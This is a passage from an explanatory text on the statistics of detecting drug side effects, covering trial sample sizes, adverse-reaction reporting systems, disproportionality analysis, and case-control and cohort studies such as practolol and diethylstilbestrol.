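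To count as significant at the usual 5 per cent level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard deviations. For an 80 per cent chance of clearing that bar, the true difference *e* must lie another 0.84 standard deviations above it, or 2.80 in all. Setting *e* equal to 2.80 standard deviations and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = 2.80² × [*b*(1 − *b*) + (*b* + *e*)(1 − *b* − *e*)] / *e*²

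For the heart attacks, *b* is 0.005 and *e* is 0.0005:

- *b*(1 − *b*) = 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.004975
- (*b* + *e*)(1 − *b* − *e*) = 0.0055 × 0.9945 = 0.005470
- The sum is 0.010445, and *e*² is 0.00000025, so dividing gives about 41,780
- Multiplying by 2.80², or 7.84, gives about 328,000

The trial therefore needs roughly 330,000 patients in each arm, or 660,000 in total. The next table repeats the calculation for other background rates, always with 1 extra case per 2,000 users.

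| Background rate | Patients needed per arm | Expected cases without the drug | Expected cases with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 19,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 47,000 | 24 | 47 |
| 1 in 200 | 328,000 | 1,640 | 1,804 |
| 1 in 20 | 3 million | 150,000 | 151,500 |

In every row, the drug injures the same share of its users. When the illness is common, the number of patients needed rises almost in proportion to the background rate. That number also roughly quadruples if the drug causes half as many extra cases.

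### How many patients companies study

Companies test few drugs on close to this many people. In 1994 the ICH agreed on a guideline, E1, for drugs that people take for more than six months to treat conditions that are not life-threatening. Under the ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), a company should give such a drug to about 1,500 people, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. By the rule of three, a harm seen in none of the 1,500 could still affect 1 user in 500. A harm seen in none of the 100 people treated for a year could affect 3 in 100 users within that time, a figure the ICH itself gives.

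The ICH did not expect trials to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000. It settled on these numbers partly because most known reactions first appear within a few months, although it acknowledged that information about timing was incomplete. It recommended larger or longer studies in some cases, such as when animal results suggest a late harm or the drug might add to an already common illness. The FDA later advised companies to count towards the 1,500 only people who had taken repeated doses, because liver damage and blood disorders often do not appear after a single dose.

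Trial programmes are close to the guideline's total and have hardly grown. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, counted everyone who had received at least one dose of a new drug before the European Union approved it. The median was 1,708 for drugs approved from 2000 to 2010, excluding those for rare diseases. An earlier British study had found 1,480 for the late 1980s. Duijnhoven and colleagues explain that companies choose the size of their trials mainly to show that a drug works.

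Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, repeated the count for 498 medicines approved from 2011 to 2023. The median safety population, again without drugs for rare diseases, was 1,787 people, so a typical drug could have injured 1 user in 600 without a case appearing in its trials. For rare-disease drugs the median was 333, so a harm to 1 user in 111 could have been missed. Vaccines, which healthy people take, had a median of 9,772.

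Bouwman and colleagues also report that the share of long-term drugs that fell short of the guideline rose from 20 to 46 per cent between the two periods. Most of that rise probably comes from missing data. The public reports had no usable six-month figure for 7 per cent of the earlier drugs and 37 per cent of the later ones. The share of drugs that definitely had fewer than 300 patients treated for six months barely changed, from 7 to 9 per cent.

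### Why more patients cannot replace time

In the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, *p* is the chance that the harm appears while researchers are still watching. Suppose a drug gives 1 user in 100 a cancer that appears ten years after the first dose. In a one-year trial, *p* is zero, so the chance of seeing a case is zero whether the trial has 1,000 patients or a million.

Researchers often report patients' total time on a drug in patient-years, which can hide this problem. A trial of 10,000 people for one year and a trial of 1,000 people for ten years both amount to 10,000 patient-years, but the first would find none of these cancers and the second about ten.

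Latency varies from person to person, so a few cases may appear early. If one in 1,000 of the cancers appeared within the first year, the rate in that year would be 1 in 100,000 users, and researchers would need about 300,000 patients for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. They would then have to distinguish it from the cancers that people of that age get anyway.

Ingenol mebutate is a gel for skin damaged by the sun. Bouwman and colleagues found that 1,165 people had used it before its approval in 2012, none of them for more than three days. It left the European market in 2020 because of a link with skin cancer. Longer treatment in the trials would have made little sense, since a course lasts only two or three days, but researchers could have followed the patients for longer afterwards.

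It was the only one of the 498 medicines that a company had withdrawn for safety reasons by October 2025, and Bouwman and colleagues conclude that monitoring after sale has been adequate. It is too early to say whether that is true for delayed harms, because the drugs approved in 2023 had been on sale for only about two years by then.

Duijnhoven and colleagues want companies to follow 1,000 to 1,500 patients over the long term. That would help with harms that take a year or two to appear, but not with those that take ten, because no company will wait that long to sell a drug, and patients who need it would object if one did. Much of the long-term evidence is also hard to interpret because, as the FDA notes, often almost all of it comes from studies with no comparison group.

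### Pooling trials

Researchers can study more patients by combining the results of past trials, a method called meta-analysis. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled trials of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold since 1999. About 36 in 10,000 patients in the comparison groups had heart attacks, and the odds of a heart attack were 43 per cent higher on the drug. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that a single trial would have needed about 30,000 patients in each arm to detect this increase. The FDA restricted the drug and the European Medicines Agency suspended it, but in 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions after a re-examination of one large trial did not confirm the danger.

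Pooling can mislead if researchers simply add up the patients. In this invented example, a drug raises the rate of heart attacks by half in both trials:

| | On the drug | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| **Trial A, low-risk patients** | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| **Trial B, high-risk patients** | 60 of 1,000 (6.0%) | 120 of 3,000 (4.0%) |
| **Both added together** | 105 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 130 of 4,000 (3.3%) |

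The totals make the drug look protective, because most of the people who took it were at low risk to begin with. Statisticians therefore compare the groups within each trial before combining the results. This is difficult with rare harms, because many trials have no cases in one group or in either. Beasley, writing for the International Network for the History of Neuropsychopharmacology, explains that analysts who work with ratios must add a small artificial number of cases to include such a trial. When there are few real cases, the number they choose can affect the answer.

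Pooling also depends on what the original researchers reported. Onakpoya (2017) urges them to report every rare event, because events that mean nothing in a single trial may form a pattern across several. Even 20 pooled six-month trials cover only six months of treatment.

### Choosing high-risk patients

Trials can also find a harm with fewer patients by studying people who are already likely to suffer it, if the drug multiplies everyone's risk. According to Duijnhoven and colleagues, a trial needs 117,697 patients per arm to detect a doubling of an illness that affects 1 person in 5,000, but only 23,511 if it affects 1 in 1,000. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial needed fewer patients because it studied heart attack survivors, who have a high death rate. By the formula above, about 370 patients in each group would have been enough to detect the excess deaths, and the trial had twice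 that number.

If the drug instead adds the same amount of risk for everyone, choosing high-risk patients makes the harm harder to find, as the table of background rates shows. Researchers seldom know beforehand which pattern a drug will follow. They must also guess which harm to look for, since people at high risk of a heart attack are not necessarily at high risk of liver failure. Even a clear result may not hold for healthier users. The trial also deliberately exposes the people the drug is most likely to injure.

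For most drugs, the FDA recommends a less drastic version, in which trials stop excluding the very old, people with other diseases and people who take other medicines. If earlier trials have raised a particular worry, the FDA suggests a "large simple safety study", in which researchers usually assign many patients at random and record only a few outcomes chosen in advance. Most such studies take place after the drug is on sale.

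## Adverse reaction reports and the statistics of signals

Once a drug is on sale, the patients who take it and the doctors who treat them are best placed to notice an unexpected reaction. A spontaneous report is an unprompted report from a doctor, patient or company that a drug may have caused a harm. Regulators search these reports for signals, meaning enough evidence of a new link between a drug and a harm to deserve investigation. Reports cost little to collect, and they can cover anyone who uses the drug, including the kinds of patients trials leave out.

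### From a suspicion to a decision

Suppose a woman starts taking a contraceptive pill containing the hormone desogestrel and has her first panic attack some weeks later. Neither she nor her doctor can tell whether the pill caused it. The European Medicines Agency, in *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026), asks people to report such suspicions even if the cause is unclear or the package leaflet already lists the side effect.

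The woman or her doctor fills in a form, and staff turn it into standard codes. The FDA codes illnesses with the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), so that "panic attack" and "attacks of panic" count as the same event. Drug names are harder to code, because companies sell the same ingredient under many brands. *WHODrug* (Lagerlund, Strese and colleagues, 2020) describes a dictionary that linked almost 500,000 product names to their ingredients by 2019.

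The coded report then joins a database, where analysts compare it with others. In one case, analysts using the World Health Organization's database noticed several reports of panic attacks in women on pills containing only desogestrel. They then used the ingredient's code to find reports on every other product that contained it.

Next, an assessor reads the individual reports to check whether the attacks began after the first pill, whether they stopped when the woman gave it up, and what else she was taking. Reporters often leave out these details. *Cardiovascular safety of propranolol oral solution in infantile hemangiomas* covers reports to the FDA on 3,277 patients who took a liquid form of propranolol, a heart drug that doctors also give to babies with certain birthmarks. The patient's age was missing for 83 per cent of them, and the time between treatment and the event was missing for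 94 per cent.

According to *The Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Crooks, 1977), staff doctors in Britain read new reports twice a week and could send a field worker to check a case. If the danger looked real, the regulator's advisers could ask the manufacturer to write to all doctors or change the drug's printed information, or they could recommend taking the drug off the market.

### The British, international and American systems

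Thalidomide prompted Britain to start its Yellow Card scheme in 1964. William Inman, who ran it, said in the 1970s that it had four people at headquarters and 60 in the field. Knox, in *Conference on adverse drug reactions*, records Inman's figure of 3,000 to 4,000 reports a year in 1975, half of them from general practitioners.

A single country may see only one or two cases of a very rare reaction, so in 1968 the World Health Organization set up a programme to pool national reports. It began with ten member countries, according to Fornasier and colleagues, and had 165 by 2019. A centre in Uppsala, Sweden, has managed the shared database, now called VigiBase, since 1978. The database holds more than 25 million reports, according to *Adverse drug reaction reporting and monitoring* (Mohsin, Alyami and colleagues, 2025).

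In the United States, companies must pass on the reports they receive, while doctors and patients report voluntarily. Mohsin and colleagues explain that in 1993 the FDA introduced MedWatch, a single programme through which professionals and consumers could report serious events. When the FDA announced a new system, it said it had been processing about 6 million reports a year, on everything from drugs to pet food, in seven separate databases that together cost about $37 million a year to run.

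The new system, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), opened on 11 March 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*. The FDA now publishes reports in real time instead of every three months. It launched AEMS with drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food, though the law firm Mintz, in its *FDA Flux March 2026 Newsletter* (2026), could find no data on animal drugs or food. The FDA planned to add medical devices, human food and tobacco by the end of May. Outsiders can now see reports sooner, but many reactions are never reported.

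### Why reports cannot give a rate

To calculate how often a drug harms people, a regulator has to know how many people were harmed and how many took it, and a file of reports contains neither number. Suppose a regulator has 50 reports of liver failure on a new drug. If doctors report one case in 20 and 100,000 people have taken the drug, it harms 1 user in 100. If doctors report half the cases and a million people have taken it, it harms 1 user in 10,000. Sales figures can narrow the range, but the regulator still has to estimate the number of users from the number of pills shipped.

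Even the number of cases can be uncertain. By the end of 2017, the European Union's database held 12.45 million reports on 7.95 million cases (Khan, Hamid and Babar, 2023, *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries*).

Under-reporting is severe wherever researchers have measured it. In an early British example from Crooks, regulators identified 53 women who had died of blood clots in 1966 and whose general practitioners knew they were on the contraceptive pill. The practitioners had reported two of the deaths, and pathologists later reported six more. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, in which the median under-reporting rate was 94 per cent.

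Doctors are more likely to report reactions that are serious and new. In ten British studies, general practitioners listed the reactions they had suspected and said which they had reported to the regulator. They had reported 9 per cent of all the suspected reactions, but 32 per cent of the serious ones that the drug's label did not mention. The higher rate helps because signals come from these serious, unlabelled reactions, but doctors still did not report most of those they suspected.

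In *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals*, Thorne, Bruggink and colleagues (2018) asked cancer specialists, pharmacists and nurses why they did not report every adverse reaction. The most common answers were that it was hard to decide what to report (45 per cent) and that reporting took too long (41 per cent). Even severe reactions may go unreported. *Visual Impairment Owing to Adverse Drug Reaction* describes 17 people in Britain with permanent sight damage thought to have been caused by a drug. Only seven of these cases were definitely known to have reached the regulator.

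Publicity also changes how much doctors report. After a newspaper story or a warning letter, they look back through their files and report old cases. Reports can then rise steeply while new injuries stay level or fall.

### Practolol

Practolol, sold as Eraldin, was a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart. It went on sale in Britain in 1970 for angina, high blood pressure and abnormal heart rhythms. In some patients it caused a scaly rash and dry, scarred eyes, occasionally leading to blindness. Others went deaf or developed sclerosing peritonitis, in which thick fibrous tissue forms around the bowel and can block it.

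Patients with these complaints went to different specialists, and each complaint alone could pass for an ordinary illness. Dry eyes and rashes are common in late middle age, and few doctors would think to blame heart tablets a patient had taken without trouble for a year or more. In 1973 doctors published two reports of an illness resembling lupus, an immune disease, in a few patients on the drug. In May and June 1974 the *British Medical Journal* printed letters about skin reactions from two dermatologists, Felix and Ive, and from an eye specialist, Peter Wright. Fuller papers followed, and in 1975 Wright described the eye and skin damage as a single syndrome.

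The health minister David Owen later told Parliament that the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the government on drug safety, became aware of the skin and eye disorders in June 1974. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, he said the committee had received some reports before then but that "these were not of a nature to cause serious concern". Doctors reported many more cases once they knew what to look for.

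| Date | Reports of suspected reactions to practolol |
|---|---|
| Before June 1974 | Some, none of which caused serious concern |
| End of 1974 | 164 (received by the manufacturer) |
| November 1975 | 1,034 |
| November 1976 | 1,261 |
| November 1977 | 1,623 |
| November 1978 | 2,185 |

*Adverse Reactions and the Community* (Teeling Smith, 1982) gives the figure for 1974. Ministers gave the later figures, which are the committee's own, in Hansard (1978) and in a further written answer that December. The committee's total more than doubled after November 1975, although practolol left clinical use the following month and most of the suspected reactions had occurred in 1974 or earlier. Doctors were reporting old cases they had not connected with the drug at the time. Ministers also warned that some of the patients would have fallen ill anyway.

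Some of the late reports were of recent injuries. Mann (2007), in *An instructive example of a long-latency adverse drug reaction*, reviewed the Yellow Cards for all 201 reported cases of sclerosing peritonitis. The condition began on average 201 weeks, or nearly four years, after the patient started the drug. The latency ranged from 26 weeks to 606 weeks, or more than 11 years. Some patients must therefore have fallen ill well after they stopped taking the tablets.

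People have drawn opposite conclusions about the Yellow Card scheme from this case. Owen said in 1976 that the reports had come in through routine monitoring (Hansard, 1976), and Mann concludes that the scheme could detect a reaction with a very long latency. Kubota (1996), in *Within-drug comparison for Prescription-Event Monitoring (PEM)*, says that the scheme failed to give an early warning and that practolol's harm went unnoticed for almost four years. The dates support Kubota, because the committee learned of the syndrome at about the time doctors published their letters, when the drug had been on sale for four years. Yellow Cards were very useful for collecting cases after that, and Mann could measure the latency only because so many arrived.

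The failure led Inman to set up a second system, prescription-event monitoring, which did not depend on a doctor suspecting the drug. Clerks who processed National Health Service prescriptions picked out those for a new drug. Some months later, Inman's unit sent each patient's doctor a green form for recording every medical event since the first prescription. The instructions gave a broken leg as an example. No doctor would blame a drug for one fracture, but an excess of fractures might mean that the drug was making patients faint or weakening their bones. At first the unit could follow only four drugs at a time, because the clerks could not reliably remember more names than that.

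### Disproportionality analysis

Although general practitioners reported so few of the deaths among women on the pill, Crooks credits the Yellow Card scheme with helping to show that pills containing more oestrogen caused more blood clots. The reports could help because they were used to compare one pill with another. If doctors report the same small fraction of clots for every brand, nobody can calculate the rate for any brand, but the reports can still show which brands are more dangerous.

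Disproportionality analysis extends this idea to a whole database. Instead of asking how many users had a reaction, analysts ask what share of a drug's reports mention it, and whether that share is unusually large. Kubota notes that British regulators had long looked at such shares informally. The formal version starts by sorting every report into one of four groups:

| | Reports of this reaction | Reports of other reactions |
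|---|---|---|
| **This drug** | *a* | *b* |
| **All other drugs** | *c* | *d* |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]

In an invented example, a database holds 400 reports on a new drug, and 20 of them mention eye damage. It also holds 100,000 reports on all other drugs, and 500 of those mention eye damage.

- For the new drug, the share is 20/400, or 5 per cent
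- For all other drugs, it is 500/100,000, or 0.5 per cent
- The PRR is 5/0.5 = 10

The share of reports that mention eye damage is ten times as high for the new drug as for the other drugs, but this does not mean that its users are ten times as likely to suffer it. In 2001 Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis, who worked with the Yellow Card data, proposed treating a drug and reaction as a possible signal if the pair had at least three reports, a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of at least 2, and a value of at least 4 on a standard statistical test (chi-squared).

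The number of users does not appear in the formula, and general under-reporting largely cancels out. If doctors had sent in half as many reports of every kind about the new drug, there would be 10 reports of eye damage out of 200, and the PRR would still be 10. But the PRR is distorted when doctors report one reaction more readily than others. If a newspaper story prompted them to send in 80 old cases of eye damage, the count would be 100 out of 480 and the PRR would rise to 42, even though there had been no new injuries.

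A signal can also disappear when a drug has many reports of some other reaction. Suppose the same drug often causes a harmless rash, and doctors send in 1,600 reports of it. The 20 reports of eye damage are now only 1 per cent of the total, and the PRR falls to 2. Confounding is also a problem, since a heart drug will attract many reports of heart failure whether or not it causes any.

None of this would have helped with practolol before 1974. Doctors who did not suspect the drug did not report the eye damage, so *a* was too small for any formula to detect a signal.

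### Estimates that rest on few reports

Ratios become unreliable when the counts are small. Another invented drug has only ten reports, one of which mentions a reaction that appears in just 10 of the 100,000 reports on other drugs. The PRR is (1/10)/(10/100,000), or 1,000, but it rests on a single report, which might be a coincidence or a coding mistake. A large database contains many such drug-reaction pairs, and they would appear at the top of a list ranked by PRR.

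In the late 1990s statisticians addressed this with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a starting assumption. Andrew Bate and colleagues published one for the World Health Organization's database in 1998, and William DuMouchel published another for the FDA's in 1999. Both compare *O*, the number of reports that list a drug and a reaction together, with *E*, the number expected if the two were unrelated. *E* is the number of reports for the drug multiplied by the number for the reaction, divided by the total number of reports in the database.

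The methods then pull the ratio *O*/*E* towards a more ordinary value, and pull harder when there are few reports. A simplified formula that the Uppsala centre later adopted shows how this works:

adjusted ratio = (*O* + 0.5) / (*E* + 0.5)

This is equivalent to starting with half a report observed and half a report expected, a ratio of 1. Real reports soon outweigh that half as they accumulate, but a single report cannot outweigh it by much. The table applies the formula to the two invented examples. The last column gives the lower end of the range that has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true ratio.

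| | Reports (*O*) | Expected (*E*) | *O*/*E* | Adjusted ratio | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Eye damage, 20 reports** | 20 | 2.07 | 9.7 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| **Rare reaction, one report** | 1 | 0.0011 | 909 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

The well-supported ratio hardly changes, while the ratio based on a single report drops from 909 to 3. Analysts usually count a combination as a signal only if the lower limit is above 1, so only the eye damage qualifies.

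Bate's version expresses the result as a base-2 logarithm, so 0 means no association and each extra point means the ratio doubles. The larger difference is in the starting assumption, which DuMouchel estimated from all the drug and reaction pairs in the database instead of fixing it beforehand. Those pairs show how often large ratios turn up in general.

Shrinkage makes detection somewhat slower. When the expected number of reports is close to zero, as it would be for a drug that causes an extremely rare malformation, the lower limit in the simplified formula passes 1 only at the third report. A doctor who knew how rare the malformation was might act on the first, so assessors still read reports of the most distinctive illnesses one at a time.

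### How often signals prove right, and how early they come

Most of what these methods pick up is already known. When Evans, Waller and Davis applied the PRR to 15 newly marketed drugs, they got 481 signals. About 70 per cent were recognised reactions, 13 per cent were probably effects of the patient's disease, and 17 per cent needed investigation. The high share of known reactions suggests that the method works, but an assessor looking for new reactions has to screen out the other signals first.

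A harder test is whether a method identifies reactions before the reference books list them. In 2000 Marie Lindquist and colleagues took drug and reaction pairs from the World Health Organization's database as it stood in 1993 and looked them up in later reference works. Of the pairs that Bate's method had flagged as new signals, 44 per cent had since become recognised reactions, compared with 15 per cent of those it had not flagged.

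Kubota tried something similar with prescription-event monitoring. For 24 drugs, he checked which of more than 1,000 kinds of event were more common in the first month of treatment than in the following five, and found 389 signals. The 1996 edition of the *British National Formulary*, the standard British guide to medicines, listed 193 of them as reactions, including 46 that had not been in the edition available during the study. So 46 of the 242 signals that were new at the time, or 19 per cent, were later recognised. The other 196 may have been coincidences or effects of the disease, but some could have been real reactions that nobody had yet confirmed.

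His comparison found every known reaction that affected more than 0.4 per cent of patients in the first month. It is much less suited to delayed harms, and Kubota says it would need changing to find them. Inman had created the system because of practolol, yet all the peritonitis cases Mann examined began after the first 25 weeks of treatment.

Suspicions that doctors publish in journals have a better record. Venning (1982) took first reports of suspected reactions from leading medical journals and checked them against 18 years of later evidence from textbooks, literature searches and the British regulator's files. Of the 47 reports that rested only on a doctor's observations, 35 were clearly correct. Doctors and editors had discarded their weaker suspicions before publication, which an automatic screen cannot do.

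There is less evidence on how early statistical screening detects reactions. In 2010 Yolanda Alvarez and colleagues studied reactions that European regulators had already identified. A statistical screen of the European database would have flagged about half of them earlier than the regulators did, by more than two years on average. The test included only reactions that somebody had eventually found, so it provides no evidence about harms that doctors never suspected.

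## Case-control and cohort studies of delayed harms

A doctor's report can raise a suspicion about a drug, but to test that suspicion researchers have to compare people who took the drug with people who did not. A cohort study follows exposed and unexposed people over time and compares how often each group falls ill. A case-control study starts with people who have the illness and similar people who do not, and compares which drugs each group took in the past.

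Doctors had used both designs to study thalidomide. McBride's count of limb defects in exposed and unexposed babies was a cohort study, and Weicker's comparison of mothers was a case-control study.

### Working out an odds ratio

A case-control study cannot measure risk directly, because the researchers decide how many healthy people to include. Of Weicker's 140 mothers, 50 had malformed children, but that was only because he had chosen them that way. What he could compare was past use of the drug:

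| | Took thalidomide | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Mothers of malformed children** | 34 | 16 |
| **Other mothers** | 2 | 88 |

- Among mothers of malformed children, the odds of having taken the drug were 34/16, or 2.125
- Among the other mothers, they were 2/88, or 0.0227
- The odds ratio is 2.125/0.0227, or about 94

If the illness is rare, this ratio is close to the relative risk, which is how many times more often users fall ill than non-users. Suppose a population contains *A* users who are ill and *B* who are well, and *C* non-users who are ill and *D* who are well. The relative risk is:

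[*A*/(*A* + *B*)] / [*C*/(*C* + *D*)]

When few people are ill, *A* + *B* is nearly the same as *B*, and *C* + *D* nearly the same as *D*, so the relative risk is close to (*A*/*B*)/(*C*/*D*). A researcher who interviews all the patients but only a fraction *f* of the healthy people will count *fB* and *fD* instead of *B* and *D*. In the ratio, *f* cancels out, so the researcher doesn't need to know it. This works only if users and non-users are equally likely to end up in the study.

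When the illness is common among users, the odds ratio exaggerates the relative risk. In McBride's figures, where a third of the exposed babies had limb defects, the relative risk is 141 and the odds ratio is 214.

A case-control study suits illnesses that are rare or slow to appear because researchers start with people who are already ill, so they don't have to follow a large group or wait years for cases. By the rule of three, a cohort study would have to follow 3,000 exposed people for 20 years to be fairly sure of seeing even one case of a cancer that strikes 1 in 1,000 of them after that time. But case-control studies often rely on participants' memories of past exposures, and a badly chosen comparison group can create a false link or hide a real one. They cover only one illness at a time, whereas a cohort study can count every illness its members get.

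### Diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen, first made by British chemists in 1938. In the 1940s Olive and George Smith, in Boston, came to believe it could prevent miscarriage. Herbst (2015), in *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment*, explains that doctors thought failing pregnancies produced too little of the hormone progesterone and that DES would correct the shortage. The Boston laboratory tests later turned out not to measure progesterone.

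In *Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol during Pregnancy have Therapeutic Value?*, Dieckmann and colleagues (1953) reported giving DES to 840 pregnant women in Chicago and an identical placebo to 806. DES did not reduce miscarriages, premature births or infant deaths. George Smith admitted in the discussion, "We also wish we had given a placebo to our controls." The Smiths still believed that DES had saved many babies, and their standing in the field helps explain why doctors kept prescribing it, according to *DES clinical experiment (prevention of late pregnancy complications), 1949*. There was also a scientific argument for prescribing it, since, as Herbst points out, the Chicago women were mostly healthy, while the Boston women had a history of bleeding or miscarriage.

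*Dangers of diethylstilboestrol* (1978) re-examined the published figures from Dieckmann's trial and found harms he had missed: significantly more miscarriages, premature births and newborn deaths among the women on DES. By then, Herbst estimates, between two and four million American women had taken the drug. Use had fallen after 1953, but *Diethylstilbestrol in Pregnancy* (Heinonen, 1972) estimated that most likely 10,000 to 16,000 exposed girls were born in the United States each year during the 1960s.

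Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital treated several young women for clear-cell adenocarcinoma, a cancer of gland cells, in the vagina. The women had looked normal at birth, and the hospital had never before recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. Doctors had no explanation until, according to the James Lind Library, one patient's mother suggested that a drug she had taken in pregnancy, DES, might be to blame. DES Action's *DES Timeline* gives the same account, but Clapp writes that a patient told her doctor about her mother's treatment.

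Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer tested the idea with a case-control study of eight patients, seven from their own hospital and one from elsewhere. According to a university summary of their paper, *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, they matched each patient with four healthy young women born at the same hospital within five days of her. They then asked all 40 mothers about bleeding, earlier miscarriages, smoking, X-rays and the drugs they had taken in pregnancy.

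| | Mothers of patients (8) | Mothers of healthy women (32) |
|---|---|---|
| **Took DES** | 7 | 0 |
| **Had lost an earlier pregnancy** | 6 | 5 |
| **Bled during this pregnancy** | 3 | 1 |
| **Smoked** | 7 | 21 |

The study appeared in April 1971. A few months later, researchers in New York State reported five more cases, all in daughters of women who had taken synthetic oestrogens. In November the FDA warned doctors not to give DES to pregnant women.

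### Why eight cases were enough

In seven of the eight matched groups, exactly one of the five mothers had taken DES, and each time it was the patient's mother. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance of this would be one in five for each group and one in 78,125 for all seven. Strictly, the case that prompted the idea should not also count as evidence for it, but without that case the chance is still only one in 15,625.

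Poor memory could not explain the result either. The odds ratio is infinite, because none of the 32 other mothers reported taking DES. If two of them had taken it and forgotten, the ratio would still be (7/1)/(2/30), or 105.

Eight cases were enough to link DES to the cancer because both the cancer and use of the drug were uncommon. Heinonen reports that 1.5 per cent of the women in one group of pregnancies at the Boston Lying-In Hospital took DES. At that rate, the expected number of users among the eight patients' mothers would be 0.12, but seven had taken it. Even if DES had been ten times as popular when these mothers were pregnant, the expected number would have been only about one.

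Confounding was a more serious objection. Doctors gave DES to women who were bleeding or had miscarried before, and the table shows that the patients' mothers had more of both problems. The troubled pregnancies, rather than DES, might have caused the cancer. But women had always had miscarriages, and this cancer had hardly ever appeared in young women before doctors began using DES.

A cohort study would have had great difficulty finding the cancer. Herbst puts the risk at about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters and the average age at diagnosis at 19. The 1971 paper mentioned 675 women treated with DES at the Lying-In Hospital. They would have had about 340 daughters, and one would expect 0.3 cases among them.

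Hoover, Hyer and colleagues (2011), in *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol*, combined three cohorts that researchers had begun following in the 1970s. They found four cases of the cancer among 4,652 exposed women and none among 1,926 unexposed women. That comparison alone is weak evidence, because 71 per cent of the women were exposed and all four cases would fall in the exposed group by chance a quarter of the time. The excess was clear only when compared with national cancer rates, at which 0.1 cases would be expected.

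The cohorts were much better at finding the other harms, which studies of cancer patients would have missed. Among the exposed women, 33 per cent had been infertile at some time, compared with 16 per cent of the unexposed. Of those who gave birth, 53 per cent of the exposed had a premature baby, compared with 18 per cent of the unexposed. Breast cancer after 40 was also more common among the exposed. One of the three cohorts consisted of daughters of women in Dieckmann's trial, in which doctors' worries about a pregnancy did not determine who received DES. The results in that cohort were similar for nearly every outcome, which is strong evidence against confounding.

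DES did not cause every case of the cancer. Herbst (1972) reported that of 66 mothers of patients in a new registry, 49 had taken DES or a related drug, nine had taken something unidentified, and eight had taken no such drug.

### Hill's considerations

In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill, the statistician behind the streptomycin trial, gave a lecture on how to decide whether a link between an exposure and an illness is causal. He listed nine things to consider. The examples below involve drugs.

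| Consideration | What it can show | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Strength** | A very large ratio, as with DES, is hard to blame on some unnoticed difference between the groups | A real harm may only double the risk of a common illness |
| **Consistency** | Different researchers in different places find the same link | All of them may have made the same mistake |
| **Specificity** | One exposure goes with one unusual illness | Many drugs cause several harms, as DES did |
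| **Temporality** | The exposure came before the illness | Early symptoms may have been the reason for taking the drug |
| **Gradient** | People who took more had more harm | Sicker patients may get higher doses, and allergies may not depend on dose |
| **Plausibility** | Biologists know how the drug could do it | It took half a century to explain thalidomide, and a neat mechanism can be irrelevant |
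| **Coherence** | The link fits other facts, such as births following thalidomide sales | Many different explanations may fit the same facts |
| **Experiment** | The harm declines when people stop using the drug, or appears in a trial | Waiting for this evidence can mean more injuries |
| **Analogy** | A similar drug is known to cause similar harm | Almost anything resembles something else |

Hill said that none of his nine viewpoints could prove causation and that "none can be required as a sine qua non", so he did not intend them as a checklist. Later epidemiologists do require temporality, because a cause has to come before its effect.

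He also argued that the evidence needed depends on what is at stake. Relatively slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because little would be lost if the suspicion were wrong. He wanted much stronger evidence before asking people to give up something they valued, such as smoking.

### From hospital wards to linked records

Few researchers could run large studies while they had to interview every patient. Jick's hospital programme, which began in Boston in 1966, reduced the work by having nurses on the wards record the drugs each patient received and what happened next. This worked well for measuring reactions that appear within days. The nurses also asked what patients had taken before admission, so the programme could run case-control studies. In 1974 it reported that heart attack patients were less likely than other patients to have used aspirin regularly.

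Inman's prescription-event monitoring brought the same kind of observation to general practice in Britain. Its cohorts had thousands of users, but it usually followed them for only months and had no untreated group.

Researchers could study far more people once they could link existing records. If a pharmacy records that a patient collected a drug in March, and a hospital records that the same patient had a heart attack in June, a computer can use the patient's number to match the two records, and can do this for everyone in a health plan. Jick's 1979 study of oestrogen and womb cancer used records from a health plan in Seattle. During the 1980s researchers did similar work with the records of the Canadian province of Saskatchewan and of Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. From 1987 a British company collected records from general practitioners' computers.

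Linked records don't rely on memory, because the pharmacist recorded the drug before anyone knew who would fall ill. But clerks and doctors create these records to pay bills or treat patients, so the records often leave out smoking, weight, diet and medicines bought without a prescription. Researchers need that information to deal with confounding.

### Hormone therapy after menopause

Oestrogen pills relieve hot flushes and other symptoms of menopause. By the 1990s many doctors also prescribed them to prevent heart disease, because cohort studies had repeatedly found less of it among users. The best known was the American Nurses' Health Study. Its 1991 results covered 48,470 postmenopausal women followed for up to ten years. The rate of serious heart disease was 44 per cent lower among women taking oestrogen than among women who had never used it, even after adjustment for age, smoking and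 other risks.

The case for causation was good by several of Hill's considerations. The finding was consistent across many studies, and it was plausible because oestrogen improves cholesterol levels.

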